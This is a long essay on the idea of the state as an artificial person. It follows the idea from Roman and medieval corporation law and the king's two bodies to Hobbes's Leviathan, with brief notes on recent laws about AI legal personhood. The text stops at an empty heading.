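# The state as an artificial person, from Hobbes to artificial intelligence

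## What it means to call a state a person

Since the Middle Ages, lawyers and political theorists have described the state as an artificial person, meaning a single body, distinct from its rulers and the people they govern, that can own property, sign treaties and owe money. Some have also described it as a machine with human beings for parts. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes did both in the seventeenth century. More recently, the political theorist David Runciman has argued that the people who built modern states and companies were handing power to artificial agents long before AI existed. People are debating these descriptions again now that AI systems can do a good deal of office work.

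The reason for talking this way is easiest to see in an old debt.

### Who owes the money

On 27 March 2015 the British Treasury announced, in *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government* (2015), that it would pay off the last four of its undated bonds, which have no fixed repayment date. Part of this debt went back to the South Sea Company, whose stock became a government liability after the company collapsed in 1720. William Gladstone consolidated this part as chancellor in 1853. Another part began with borrowing in 1752, and later governments used it to help pay for the Napoleonic and Crimean wars, the abolition of slavery and a loan for the relief of distress in Ireland. The Treasury planned to repay the final £382 million on 5 July 2015, bringing its total repayments on such bonds to £2.6 billion.

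In 2015 the British Treasury repaid bondholders for borrowing that dated from 1752. Everyone who had borrowed or lent the money was long dead, and the taxpayers of 2015 had never voted for the loan. The Treasury still treated the payment as a debt rather than a gift to the bondholders, which raises the question of who owed it.

The ministers who signed for a state's loan are unlikely to be the ones who owe it, since they borrowed as holders of an office and their heirs were never billed. The government, meaning the ministers and officials who run a country's affairs at a given time, is a better candidate, but the debts remain when a government falls, sometimes even after a revolution. Lina Weber, in *National debt and political allegiance in eighteenth-century Britain*, points out that the French revolutionaries of 1789 planned a completely new state but still decided to honour the old monarchy's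 debts. The Batavian revolutionaries, who overthrew the authorities of the Dutch Republic, also honoured the debts of its provinces.

The remaining possibility is that the people owe the debt. The historian Quentin Skinner (2013) rejects this answer in *A Genealogy of the State*, arguing that a large enough debt would be beyond the people's means. This is not his best argument, because a state raises nearly all its money from the people. A bigger difficulty is that the population turns over, so that none of the British people of 1752 were still alive in 2015. If "the British people" instead names something that outlasts its members, then it does not name a set of human beings, and that something is very like what Skinner proposes instead.

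Skinner proposes that the state itself owes the money. The state is a person by fiction, with what Hobbes called an artificial eternity of life, so it can take on obligations that no government or single generation could meet. Skinner even argues that current contract law leaves no other way to make sense of such debts.

That may be too strong. Each government in a chain could adopt its predecessor's debts because it hopes to borrow again, with no lasting debtor behind them. The French case fits this description about as well as it fits Skinner's, since the revolutionaries *decided* to pay. But this account does not easily explain why a government that refuses to pay is in default. If each new government were a new party, refusing would be no worse than turning down an offer, and creditors have never seen it that way.

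Treaties raise the same difficulty. The political theorist Sean Fleming argues in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash* that if treaty obligations attached to the government or to the citizens, they would lapse whenever the government changed or one generation replaced another.

### The vocabulary

This report needs to distinguish the state from the government, although the two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. The state is the lasting political body in whose name governments act. The government is whoever runs the state's affairs at a given time. The sovereign is the person or assembly with final authority to act for the state, such as an absolute monarch or a parliament.

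A legal person is anything the courts recognise as able to hold rights and duties. A corporation is one kind of legal person, which courts treat as a single holder of rights and debts, whoever its members are. A shipping firm, for example, can sue under its own name, and it still owes its suppliers after all its founders have died. The legal historian Frederic Maitland (1901) begins *The Crown as Corporation* with the jurist Frederick Pollock's remark that the state is, politically speaking, the greatest of artificial persons. Pollock cautioned that countries differ in whether their law treats the state itself or its titular head as an artificial person, and that English lawyers say the Crown is a corporation.

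A "person" in this sense doesn't need a mind. A company, for example, can own warehouses though it feels nothing. In *The Rights Monster*, a paper against personhood for AI, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) distinguish the natural personhood of human beings, which they base on consciousness, from the juristic personhood of companies. Only juristic personhood matters for the debt.

Representation means acting in someone else's name so that the act counts as theirs. Fleming argues that political representation involves three parties, rather than just voters and the politicians they choose. Subjects authorise their representatives, the representatives act in the name of the state, and the state shares out the benefits and burdens among its subjects. Fleming explains in *Why the Leviathan needs a leash* that when an official with the proper authority borrows money, the borrowing is an act of state and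 the debt is the state's. The debt lasts as long as the state does. Because a state cannot do anything on its own, individuals eventually have to provide the money.

People can dispute how much a country can change before it becomes a different state, free of the old state's debts. The French revolutionaries could have raised this point but chose not to. Even if calling the state a person settles who the debtor is, the debt may still be unfair to the people who pay it. Fleming asks why a generation of young Greeks should suffer for loans that governments took out before those Greeks could vote, or why Iraqis should have paid for a war waged by a dictator who terrorised them. He does not think making citizens pay in this way is just by the standards that apply between individuals, where it looks like guilt by association. He makes the more modest claim that it can be politically legitimate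 under certain conditions.

### Person, agent and machine

People who call the state an artificial person often mean more than that it has rights and duties. They may mean that it is an agent, which forms aims and acts on them. They may also mean that it is a machine, whose parts are arranged to keep working even when the people filling them change. These claims are easy to confuse. The state's ability to owe money supports only the first, that it has rights and duties, because a debtor does not have to want anything.

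New Zealand has a legal person that makes no decisions. The *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025* made the mountain Taranaki and its neighbouring peaks a legal person named Te Kāhui Tupua, with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. A body of eight members exercises these on its behalf and serves as its "human face and voice". Trustees for the local iwi, or Māori tribes, appoint four members, and the Minister of Conservation appoints the other four. The iwi regard the mountains as ancestors, and Parliament recognised Te Kāhui Tupua as a living whole, but the legal arrangement never requires the mountain to decide anything. The mountain is not a machine either, because it has no posts for people to fill. It is also spared some of a landowner's usual liabilities, since the Crown is liable for any contamination of the national parkland held in the mountain's name.

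A fox stalking a rabbit is an agent because it has an aim and adjusts its behavior to achieve it. It is not a person, because it cannot sue or be made to pay a debt in court. Nor is it a machine in the present sense, because it does not consist of jobs that another fox could take over.

Software is a more awkward case because it can be both an agent and a machine. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. If asked to arrange a trip, it might compare flights, fill in the forms and pay. Tennessee legislators amended the state's code in April 2026 so that "person" does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a program, computer hardware or any type of machine, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. An AI agent can still carry out tasks in Tennessee, but it cannot have legal obligations there.

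A line of neighbours passing buckets from a well to a burning house is a machine, but it is neither a person nor an agent. Anyone who can pass a bucket can join, and anyone can leave as long as the others close the gap. The neighbours want to put the fire out, but the line has no wants of its own, and it doesn't own anything, including the buckets.

Philosophers use the term "group agent" for a group that forms judgements and pursues aims that can't be worked out from those of its members taken one by one. Neighbours who hold meetings and vote on which houses to save might be an example. Theorists of international relations disagree over whether states are group agents. Each claim about a state needs its own evidence. Debts and treaties are evidence that it is a person, and a tax office that keeps collecting while its entire staff turns over is evidence that it works like a machine. Neither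 shows that the state has aims beyond those of the people in charge.

Fleming accepts that the state is a person but denies that it is an agent. Following Hobbes, he holds that anything an authorised representative speaks and acts for can be a person, and on that view a state can no more act by itself than a bridge can. Jerónimo Rilla, in *Rilla on Leviathan on a Leash*, identifies this separation of personhood from agency as the main conclusion of Fleming's reading. Other definitions blur the two. The summary of a 2008 lecture by Skinner (2016), in *What is the State?*, describes the state as the agency that wields sovereign power over a territory. "Agency" there may mean only "body", as in "travel agency", but a reader could take it to mean the capacity to act.

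The slide can have consequences. On the theory that Skinner wants to revive, a government acts acceptably only if it promotes the safety and welfare of the person of the state, and with them the common good. In a national crisis, he adds, there is a strong case that the state is the person whose life most urgently needs saving. He acknowledges the liberal objection, which he takes from John Rawls, that justice gives each individual a protection that not even the welfare of society can override. He answers that rights must sometimes give way in an emergency. Perhaps they must, but the debt puzzle doesn't establish that. A bankrupt shipping firm was a person in the sense the puzzle requires, and nobody thinks other people's rights should be overridden to prevent its liquidation.

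American legislators have confused consciousness with legal personhood. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. A bill in Ohio denies that any AI system is conscious. One in Washington, which followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, refuses legal status to AI, along with atmospheric gases and the weather. The Washington bill is closer to the legal question, because a legislature can refuse to let software hold property without deciding whether the software is conscious, just as it can charter a company without deciding whether the company is conscious.

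A proposed law in Delaware would let AI agents manage companies. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Holly Quinn, 2026) describes the plan and the questions it raises about oversight, liability and transparency. According to *Delaware AIC* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026), the new entity, called an AIC, could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all within an officially supervised trial. This does not strictly contradict Tennessee's position that software is not a person, because the person in Delaware would be the company that the software manages.

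### Bodies with human parts

A company without a human manager would be a kind of artificial person that hardly anyone who worked out the theory had in mind. Hobbes, Maitland and their successors disagreed about almost everything else, but they all wrote about bodies made up of human beings. There are signs that this is changing. The conclusion of Fleming's *Leviathan on a leash* has a section titled "Cyborg States and Robotic Representatives". Still, most later arguments borrow from the older ones, so which of the older conclusions depend on the parts being human?

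The British bonds show why this is hard to answer quickly. Ministers arranged the loans, clerks kept the registers and paid the interest, and generations of taxpayers supplied the money. Theorists did not have to specify that a clerk can resign, that a soldier can refuse to fire on people who will not pay their taxes, or that a minister might be ashamed to default, because these things were true of every state that had existed. A debt would seem to be just as binding if software had kept the register. But if software replaced both the clerk and the soldier, it is much less clear whether one could still claim that a sovereign acts with its subjects' authority, or that a state is a machine its makers can stop.

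## Medieval lawyers on corporations and the king's two bodies

### The town, the court and the ship

Some fifteen hundred years before the British loans of 1752, Roman jurists had worked out how a town could owe money that its inhabitants did not owe. Their opinions survive mostly in the Digest, a collection of excerpts that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. Ulpian, who wrote early in the third century, held that a debt to a corporate body is not a debt to its individual members, and that the members do not owe what the body owes.

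A merchant who had sold grain to a town therefore couldn't collect payment from an individual resident. The merchant had to sue the town, and someone had to appear in court for it. Gaius, a jurist of the second century, explained how this worked for the few associations that the authorities allowed, such as partnerships of tax collectors and the guilds of bakers and shipowners at Rome. Like a town, each had common property, a common chest and an agent, whose acts counted as the acts of all the members. If nobody came to defend an association, the provincial governor seized its common property, and sold it if the members ignored a warning, but Gaius mentions no claim on the members' own property.

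Ulpian added that it makes no difference whether all the members stay, some leave, or all are replaced. Even a sole surviving member could sue in the association's name, though Ulpian did not say what happened when that member died.

Alfenus Varus, a jurist of the first century BC, had already defended this kind of continuity at more length. He considered whether a case was still the same after several judges had dropped out partway through and others had replaced them. He answered that it would be the same even if every judge had changed. A legion, he argued, remains the same legion after many of its soldiers have died and been replaced. The Roman people were the same people as a century earlier, though perhaps nobody from that time was still alive, and a ship is the same ship after carpenters have replaced every plank. Anyone who denied this, he said, would have to deny being the person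 they were a year ago, since philosophers teach that tiny particles leave our bodies every day and others take their place. He concluded that a thing stays the same as long as its form does.

This works well for a ship, because anyone can see its form, but the form of a people is harder to define. Aristotle thought that a city with a new constitution was a different city, and he left open whether the new city had to honour the old one's contracts. Alfenus's examples also only replace planks with planks and soldiers with soldiers, so they do not cover software replacing a soldier.

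### Whether a bishop could excommunicate a town

When scholars at Bologna revived the study of the Digest around 1100, Europe had a growing number of bodies that needed such rules: cathedral chapters, monasteries, guilds, universities and self-governing towns. Lawyers used the word *universitas* for any of them. The church's lawyers, the canonists, had a problem that Ulpian never faced. A bishop could excommunicate a wrongdoer, cutting that person off from the sacraments until they repented, and the canonists had to decide whether he could do the same to a whole chapter or town.

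Around 1215, Johannes Teutonicus, who taught at Bologna, considered whether a *universitas*, or corporate body, can do wrong. *La tradición canónica sobre la responsabilidad penal de universitates y collegia* (Viejo-Ximénez, 2022) traces how he came to the question. He was writing notes on Gratian's *Decretum*, the standard textbook of church law. One text in it describes a bishop as married to his church, and accuses a church of adultery if it takes a second bishop while the first is alive. Johannes inferred that if a church can commit adultery, it can do wrong, and so can any *universitas*. This contradicted Ulpian, who allowed an action for fraud only against the town councillors who had committed it, not against the people of the town.

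Johannes sided with Ulpian. Suppose a bishop excommunicates a cathedral chapter, its canons all die without seeking absolution, and new canons replace them. It is still the same church, so it is still excommunicated, and the new canons suffer for something they had no part in. Johannes thought this absurd and concluded that a bishop could excommunicate only the leaders.

His argument relies on the same continuity that Alfenus claimed for the ship, and doesn't depend on any theory of what a corporation is. Lenders are glad when a debt outlives the people who ran it up, as the British bonds did, but hardly anyone wants guilt to pass on in the same way.

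Sinibaldo Fieschi, another canonist, became Pope Innocent IV in 1243. In April 1246 he forbade by decree the excommunication of a *universitas* or college and confined the penalty to its guilty members. Part of the reasoning, according to Simendic (2011) in *Hobbes on Persona, Personation, and Representation*, was that such bodies have no souls and are persons only by fiction. Lawyers developed from this the term *persona ficta*, for a corporation that they treat as one person although it has neither body nor soul.

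It is uncertain how much Innocent meant by his phrase *fingatur una persona*, roughly "let it be imagined as one person". It reads as advice on how to handle a group in a lawsuit. The legal historian Robert Feenstra argues, in Simendic's summary, that later lawyers moved the stress from "one" to "imagined", and so arrived at a separate class of fictitious persons. Viejo-Ximénez likewise warns against crediting the canonists with the modern idea of a legal person. He writes that they found it hard to tell the body from its members, and that they worried mainly that the innocent might suffer for the guilty. The historian Ernst Kantorowicz thought that Innocent had made it possible to treat any organised group as a juristic person distinct from every human being. Both views may be right, since Innocent need not have intended what later lawyers did with his phrase.

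The philosopher William of Ockham objected that a fictitious person would exist only in the mind, but that corporations are real because they consist of real people, as a convent consists of friars.

Corporations could not be excommunicated, but they could still be penalised. Innocent wrote that only wrongdoers could be accused and punished, yet he allowed people to sue a corporation, and judges to fine it, for what its rulers had done. Guillaume Durand, writing later in the century, exempted corporations more fully. He argued that a corporation neither commits offences nor suffers punishment for them, because it has no soul for excommunication to bind. Viejo-Ximénez shows that this was not the settled view of the medieval church, though modern commentators have often quoted it as such. The standard commentary on Gratian included a note by Bernardus Compostellanus, who proposed that where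 the law says a corporation cannot commit fraud, the reader should add the word "easily", which would make corporate crime rare but possible.

Canon law kept penalties for whole communities until 1983. The usual one was the interdict, which suspends religious services. An interdict on a town closes the churches to people who have done nothing wrong, so Johannes's objection to excommunication largely applies to it too.

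### Cities that outlive their citizens

The self-governing cities of northern Italy raised the same problem on a larger scale. They were nominally subject to the emperor, but many made laws and waged war without asking him. Bartolus of Sassoferrato (1313–1357), the most influential scholar of Roman law in his century, held that a city which recognised no superior was its own prince. This made the citizens collectively a ruler, but lawyers still had to explain how so many people could act as one.

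Bartolus accepted most of Ockham's position. He wrote that the philosophers are right that a university is in reality nothing other than its scholars, but that by a fiction of law it represents a single person distinct from them. As proof, he noted that a university remains the same when all its scholars leave and others arrive, just as a people remains the same after everyone in it has died and others have succeeded them. Bartolus needed the fiction because a list of members could not explain what lawyers said every day about cities and their property, not because he thought it revealed a hidden entity.

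The city acted through its council, which Bartolus said represented the mind of the people. Much of the procedure came from the Digest, under which nobody could sue in a city's name unless a law authorised it or the councillors voted for it with at least two thirds of them present. If the council left the choice of an agent to two magistrates, the agent they picked counted as the choice of the whole body. An official several steps removed from any citizen could therefore commit them all. According to Simendic, Bartolus also treated a crime committed in a place subject to a city as a crime against the person of its citizens, which gave the city its own grievance in addition to the victim's.

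Bartolus's pupil Baldus de Ubaldis (1327–1400) did more to extend this reasoning from cities to kingdoms. Lawyers wanted to know whether a king had to keep his predecessor's promises. Baldus answered that the realm and the royal office, which he called the king's *dignitas*, do not die. He described the office as a public person that only the intellect could perceive, and the living king as its instrument. A promise made on behalf of the office therefore bound whoever held it next, which is close to the British Treasury's position on its old bonds.

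But a kingdom is less like a city than this suggests, because citizens could elect a council and replace it, whereas a king usually inherited his position. Under Baldus's theory, no one but the king could speak for the realm, even if he and the realm disagreed.

### Two bodies for one king

English lawyers had a practical reason to want a king who could not die. In early medieval England the king's peace, the protection that made violence an offence against the king, lapsed when he died. Maitland quotes Pollock's description of the result: "every man that could forthwith robbed another."

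The best-known solution came out of a dispute over a lease. Edward VI, who became king at nine, leased out land while he was still under age. The land belonged to the Duchy of Lancaster, a family estate that earlier kings had kept separate from the lands of the Crown. An ordinary minor could cancel such a lease, so in the reign of Elizabeth I lawyers asked whether this one was valid. The lawyer Edmund Plowden published the judges' answer in his *Reports* of 1571. The judges said that the king has a natural body, which can be young, foolish or ill, and a body politic, made up of policy and government, which nobody can see or touch and which is never under age. They found the lease valid because a weakness in the king's natural body does not undo what he does in his body politic.

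Baldus had argued that the royal office outlasted the king. English law went further, since the body politic also made up for a boy king's incapacity while he was alive.

In another of Plowden's cases, quoted by Kantorowicz in an extract that the Library of Social Science publishes, the judges said that as to the body politic "the King never dies". Lawyers called a king's death his "demise", a word they also used for a transfer of property, because the body politic passed from a dead natural body to a living one. In the same passage, the judges described the king and his subjects as together composing the corporation. This was an older view, in which the Crown was a body of many members with the king at its head. According to *The king's two bodies and the Crown a corporation sole* (2021), lawyers gradually gave up this view after Plowden and confused the king's body politic with the office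 of kingship.

The lawyers were left with the corporation sole, a corporation with one member, modelled on the parish priest. Land that a parson bought as a private man went to his heirs, while land he held as parson went to the next parson. The king became a second example, though he fit the model poorly, because parishioners do not owe their parson allegiance as subjects owe it to a king.

In Calvin's Case (1608) the judges had to decide which of the king's two bodies his subjects owed allegiance to. Robert Calvin was a child born in Scotland after its king, James VI, had also become James I of England. His guardians claimed land for him in England, which an alien could not own. If subjects owed allegiance to the English body politic, a child born in Scotland owed none and was an alien. The judges ruled that subjects owed allegiance to the natural man, and since the same man was king of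 both countries, Calvin was not an alien. Sir Edward Coke, the chief justice who reported the case, reasoned that a body politic has no soul and is made by men. He also condemned as treasonable the idea that subjects owed loyalty to the Crown more than to the man who wore it, which he blamed on two favourites of Edward II.

Coke's most quoted words on corporations come from the Sutton's Hospital case (1612). Thomas Sutton, a very rich commoner, had left his fortune to found an almshouse and school in London. His heir argued that the hospital had never properly become a corporation and so could not take the property, but the hospital won. As Simendic recounts, Coke listed what a corporation needed: lawful authority, people to incorporate, a name, a place and adequate words. The authority could come from a royal charter, Parliament, the common law or long custom. He denied that a corporation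 needed a head, pointing to merchant guilds that had managed without one.

Coke wrote that a corporation is invisible and immortal and "resteth onely in intendment and consideration of the Law", meaning it exists only in how the law regards it. It cannot commit treason or be outlawed or excommunicated, because it has no soul. It cannot swear loyalty, and it appears in court only by attorney. Simendic takes Coke to deny that corporations can be held responsible at all, which seems too strong. English judges had questioned since the fifteenth century whether a corporation could commit a trespass, but in practice they let people sue corporations for it.

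### King against king

In 1642 the two Houses of Parliament used the doctrine against Charles I, which Coke would have hated. Charles and Parliament both claimed control of the militia, and when Parliament ordered the counties to raise troops without his consent, Charles forbade it. The Houses replied that their orders carried royal authority even though the king personally opposed them, because he exercised his power with more authority through Parliament, his highest court, than through his private wishes. By this reasoning, their soldiers could fight Charles in the king's name.

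The judges in Plowden's reports had protected the Crown from the king's natural limitations, such as being under age. They never said who should speak for the body politic when an adult king of sound mind disagreed with his own institutions. Parliament claimed that role. A royalist could reply with Coke's ruling in Calvin's Case that allegiance was due to the natural man. The royalist had the better legal precedent, though the case had concerned a child's right to own land, not a king at war with his Parliament.

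Henry Parker, a pamphleteer on Parliament's side, based his argument on the people instead. Simendic reports that Parker thought the whole people cannot gather and decide anything, so the smaller body that represents them has to create their single will. This made the king's body politic unnecessary, since the people already had a voice. But if the people had no common will until Parliament created one, it is hard to see how they could object that Parliament had got it wrong.

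### Kantorowicz and his critics

The doctrine's modern reputation owes most to *The King's Two Bodies* (1957) by Kantorowicz, a German historian of Jewish ancestry who fled Nazi persecution and settled in the United States. He argued that Plowden's strange language came from a long religious tradition. Theologians had distinguished the true body of Christ, present in the Eucharist, from his mystical body, the church. Over several centuries lawyers applied similar language to kingdoms and their kings, and Kantorowicz argued that this gave secular government a sacred character of its own.

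He acknowledged that the doctrine was Elizabethan, as *The king's two bodies and the Crown a corporation sole* points out, and did not claim that medieval judges had applied it. His argument was about where the ideas came from, and he supported it with a great deal of evidence from literature, liturgy and law. It is weaker as an explanation of why the Elizabethan judges ruled as they did. They needed to uphold a lease, and almost any theory that separated the king's office from his age would have let them do so.

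He also left out much of the church. In his preface he apologised for having no chapter on bishops and popes, but maintained that he had dealt with them indirectly (Baldisson, *The Pope's Two Bodies*, 2024). The omission matters because church lawyers had faced the problem of succession early. They had ruled that when the pope delegated a case to an abbot by title rather than by name, the next abbot could continue it, because the office does not die. One medieval writer gave the pope three bodies, as officer, individual and sinner. The historian Francesco Terlizzi discusses this theory in a volume reviewed in sehepunkte (*Ernst Kantorowicz (1895-1963). Storia politica come scienza culturale*, 2016).

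Maitland had mocked these ideas half a century before Kantorowicz. Simendic quotes him calling the corporation sole a "curious freak of English law" and concluding that it was "either a natural man or a juristic abortion". His serious objection was that a corporation is meant to ensure that someone is still there when a member dies, which a corporation with only one member cannot do. When a parson died, English lawyers had to say that the ownership of his church's land was in suspense until a new parson arrived. For kings they avoided the gap by declaring that the successor took over at once, which is a rule about inheritance and needs no second body. Maitland thought that talk of kings who never die and can do no wrong had done harm. He had his own theory of what groups are, but his objection to the corporation sole holds without it.

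Joseph Canning, a historian of medieval political thought, has since reexamined Kantorowicz's use of Baldus. According to sehepunkte, Canning found that Kantorowicz cites Baldus more than any author except Dante, and so brought Baldus's theory of corporations to a much wider audience. Canning treats the subject as legal history rather than as the history of political language. Read as part of a lawyer's opinion on whether a king must keep his predecessor's promises, Baldus's undying royal office looks like a way to make contracts last, though in a book about political theology it looks related to the mystical body of Christ. Baldus may well have meant both, but the legal purpose is enough to explain his answer.

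### What a lawyer could have said in 1640

In 1640, a lawyer in London or Bologna could have said with some confidence that a town's citizens did not own its land, that the town would still owe its debts after they died, and that its agent could bind it by signing a contract.

The same lawyer would have struggled with a town whose agent had lied, because fraud requires an intention to deceive. The voting rules established which decisions counted as the town's, but not that the town had intended anything. Ulpian would have had the victim sue the councillors. Bernardus would have accepted in rare cases that the town itself was guilty, and Durand would have said it could not be guilty because it had no soul.

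It was also unclear who should bear the punishment. Innocent IV let judges fine a corporation for what its rulers had done, and the money came out of the common chest. When the corporation was a town, citizens who had opposed the offence would pay along with everyone else, and so might people who moved there years later, if the council borrowed to cover the fine.

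## Hobbes's state as a machine made of people

In January 1649, after more than six years of intermittent civil war, the winning side beheaded Charles I. Thomas Hobbes was in Paris, where he had fled in 1640, before the fighting started. For a time he taught mathematics there to the king's exiled son. In 1651 he published *Leviathan*, named after a sea monster in the Bible. He argued that people can escape civil war only by submitting to a sovereign who shares power with nobody. The book offended other royalists so badly that he had to seek protection from the republic that had executed the king. The frontispiece shows a giant with a monarch's head and a body made of smaller people.

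### The artificial man

Hobbes opens the introduction to *Leviathan* by defining life as a motion of limbs that begins in some main part inside. He then asks why automata, engines that, like a watch, move by springs and wheels inside them, should not have an artificial life. He describes an animal's heart as a spring, its nerves as strings and its joints as wheels. People who build automata imitate nature, he says, and when they make a state they imitate nature's best work, the human being.

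He then describes the parts of this artificial man. Sovereignty is the soul, because it gives the body life and motion. Magistrates and other officers are the joints. Reward and punishment are the nerves, which connect each joint to the sovereign and move it to do its duty. On this picture, a tax collector who doesn't expect to be paid for honest work or jailed for stealing is something like a paralysed arm.

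The wealth of the members is the body's strength, and the people's safety is its business. In the chapter on the sovereign's duties, Hobbes explains that safety includes both survival and the comforts people can earn by lawful work. Counsellors are the body's memory, and equity and laws are its artificial reason and will. Concord is health, sedition is sickness and civil war is death. Hobbes likens the agreements that first joined the parts to God's words in Genesis, "Let us make man."

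Lawyers had compared kingdoms to bodies for centuries, but nobody has to build a natural body. Hobbes's state has to be built, and he promises to describe "the matter thereof, and the artificer; both which is man." People are both its parts and its makers, whereas a watchmaker is not part of the watch. Unlike the parts of a watch, people also have views on how the state should work, and some want to redesign it.

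Because the builders of a state are people, they can also learn about their material by examining themselves, which a watchmaker cannot do with brass. Hobbes tells anyone who would govern a nation to look inward, because hope and fear work alike in everyone, even though people hope for and fear different things.

### What makes it move

In the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives six reasons why people need a government when bees and ants live together without one. People compete for honour, for example, and many think they could run things better than whoever is in charge. They can also use words to make good look evil. Bees agree by nature, but people agree only by making promises, which are unreliable if nobody can enforce them.

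Hobbes's solution is a covenant, or binding promise, that everyone makes with everyone else. Each person gives up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly, the sovereign, on condition that the others do the same. Each also agrees to treat whatever the sovereign does as their own act. Hobbes calls this authorisation, and his account of the state as a person depends on it. The sovereign makes no promise in return but can call on the strength of all the subjects. The terror of that strength lets the sovereign "form the wills of them all" to keep the peace and to help one another against foreign enemies.

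The force that frightens each subject therefore comes from the other subjects. A farmer who refuses to pay a tax faces the constable, then the neighbours who would help the constable, and eventually the army. All of them obey partly because they face the same threat. It is harder to see how this arrangement starts, since a sovereign needs some people to obey before he can frighten the rest. Hobbes allows that some states begin by conquest, when the victor arrives with an army, but something must already have made that army obey.

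Hobbes describes the laws as artificial chains that run from the sovereign's lips to the subjects' ears. The chains are easy to break, but they hold because breaking them is dangerous. He also insists that people who act out of fear act freely. A man who throws his goods into the sea to keep a ship from sinking does it willingly and could have refused. Similarly, anyone who obeys the law for fear of punishment could have disobeyed. The people who make up Hobbes's state therefore choose to act, unlike the parts of an ordinary machine.

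### Officials as organs

Hobbes returns to the anatomy in chapter 23, *Of the Publique Ministers of Soveraign Power*. A public minister is someone the sovereign employs and authorizes to represent the state in some business. Regents and provincial governors resemble the nerves and tendons that move the limbs. Judges and those who teach the people their duty are the voice. Officers who carry out sentences, put down riots and arrest criminals are the hands, and whatever they do with the sovereign's authority counts as the state's act. Officials who receive the people's petitions are the ear.

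Hobbes leaves some people off the list whom one might expect to find there. A steward in the royal household is not a public minister, because he serves the king as a man. Like the judges in Plowden's reports, Hobbes gives a monarch both a natural and a political capacity. A spy works for the state and is its eye, but he is only a private minister, because nobody abroad knows whom he represents. The common soldier fights for the state but does not represent it, because he has no one under his command to represent it to. A counsellor who only gives advice does not represent it either.

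Most of the people who do the state's work are therefore parts of the state but not its representatives. This distinction determines whose act an order is, but it makes little difference to whether anyone carries the order out. A general's order is the state's order, but it has no effect if the soldiers don't obey it.

### Bad builders, not bad bricks

Foreign armies can destroy any state, however well designed, but Hobbes is more interested in states that collapse from within. In chapter 29, *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* of a state, he blames these collapses on people as "the Makers, and orderers" of states, not as the material states are made of. He says people grow tired of fighting and sincerely want to join together in one solid building, but they don't know how to make suitable laws and lack the humility to let anyone smooth off their rough edges. Without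 "a very able Architect", they build something rickety that falls on their descendants.

The argument for blaming the makers depends on Hobbes's earlier claim that the passions are the same in everyone. If every state is made of the same proud and frightened people, then the difference between a state that lasts for centuries and one that breaks down in a generation must come from how those people are arranged. A country can't count on getting wiser kings or more virtuous subjects, so it gains little by waiting for them. Hobbes thought that making and maintaining states followed definite rules, as geometry does, and was not a skill picked up by practice, like tennis.

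Many of the faults he lists are in the state's design. One is a ruler who accepts less power than the job requires. The Athenians once made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis, so Solon had to pretend to be mad to propose it. Another fault is divided power, as when an assembly controls taxes, one man commands the forces, and laws need the consent of both and of a third party. Hobbes compares this to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side, and adds that the comparison would be exact if a third had grown out of the other side. English readers would have recognised the king, the Lords and the Commons.

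The distinction between makers and material is less clear than it looks. A lack of humility is surely a defect in the material. So are several of the other diseases in the chapter, such as the belief that every private person may judge good and evil, or the taste for killing kings that young men supposedly acquire from Greek and Roman books. Hobbes could answer that a good design includes teaching. He gives the sovereign the right to decide which doctrines people may teach and who examines books before publication, because he thinks people's actions follow from their opinions. This answer saves his claim about design, but only by making the state shape the people it is made of, including by censoring books.

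### What the parts may refuse

Teaching cannot change some features of the people who make up the state. People submit to a sovereign to stay alive, and Hobbes holds in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* that no one can give away the right to defend their own body. If a court justly condemns a thief to hang, the sovereign has the right to execute him, but he still has the right to resist. Hobbes says people may also refuse orders to kill or wound themselves, to go without food or medicine, or to confess to a crime without the promise of a pardon.

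Hobbes thinks that a man whom the sovereign orders to fight may often refuse without injustice, for instance if he sends a capable substitute, although the sovereign may still put him to death for refusing. Hobbes also allows for natural cowardice, so soldiers who run away out of fear act dishonourably but not unjustly. Anyone who enlists or takes the king's money loses that excuse. When the state needs everyone who can carry a weapon, they must all fight.

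The rule behind these cases is that subjects may not refuse if refusing would defeat the purpose for which they set up a sovereign. Hobbes applies it to killing as well. By submitting, a subject says in effect "kill me, or my fellow, if you please", which is different from promising to do the killing. A conscript told to fire on people who won't pay their taxes could therefore refuse unless the state's power to keep the peace depended on those shots, which he and his captain would probably dispute.

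Hobbes defines these liberties narrowly. Nobody may resist the state in defence of someone else, guilty or innocent, because such a liberty would take away the state's means of protecting anyone. Rebels who all expect the death penalty may defend one another, because each is defending his own life. They lose that justification as soon as the sovereign offers them a pardon.

The widest limit on obedience is that subjects owe it only as long as the sovereign can protect them, which applies to everyone at once. When an enemy's final victory ends that protection, the soul, in Hobbes's image, has left the body, and the members may look for protection wherever they can find it. This was a practical matter for a royalist in 1651, because the republic could protect people in England and the king's son could not.

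### "What shall force the army?"

Hobbes returned to the problem of obedience in *Behemoth*, a dialogue about the civil war that he wrote in 1668. One speaker remarks that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people." Hobbes also has a speaker ask what can force people to obey the laws if they do not know their duty. An army might, but "what shall force the army?" London's militia had sided with Parliament, and the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's own guard, had murdered their sultan.

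This is fairly consistent with the terror of *Leviathan*, though the two seem to conflict. A soldier who expects his comrades to obey has good reason to fear disobeying. If he begins to suspect that they will not obey, he loses that fear, even though the law and the penalties have not changed. Terror depends on what people believe about one another, and those beliefs can change within hours. They can also build up gradually, which would help to explain how a sovereign first gains power.

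*Behemoth* contains some contrary evidence, which suggests that power rests on money. Hobbes thought that few ordinary people cared much about either cause and that most would have fought for whoever paid them, so Charles could have raised enough soldiers if he had had the money. But he was short of money largely because his subjects thought he had no right to take theirs without their consent, and in *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* Hobbes had already traced a state's trouble in raising money to that opinion.

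### Whether he meant it literally

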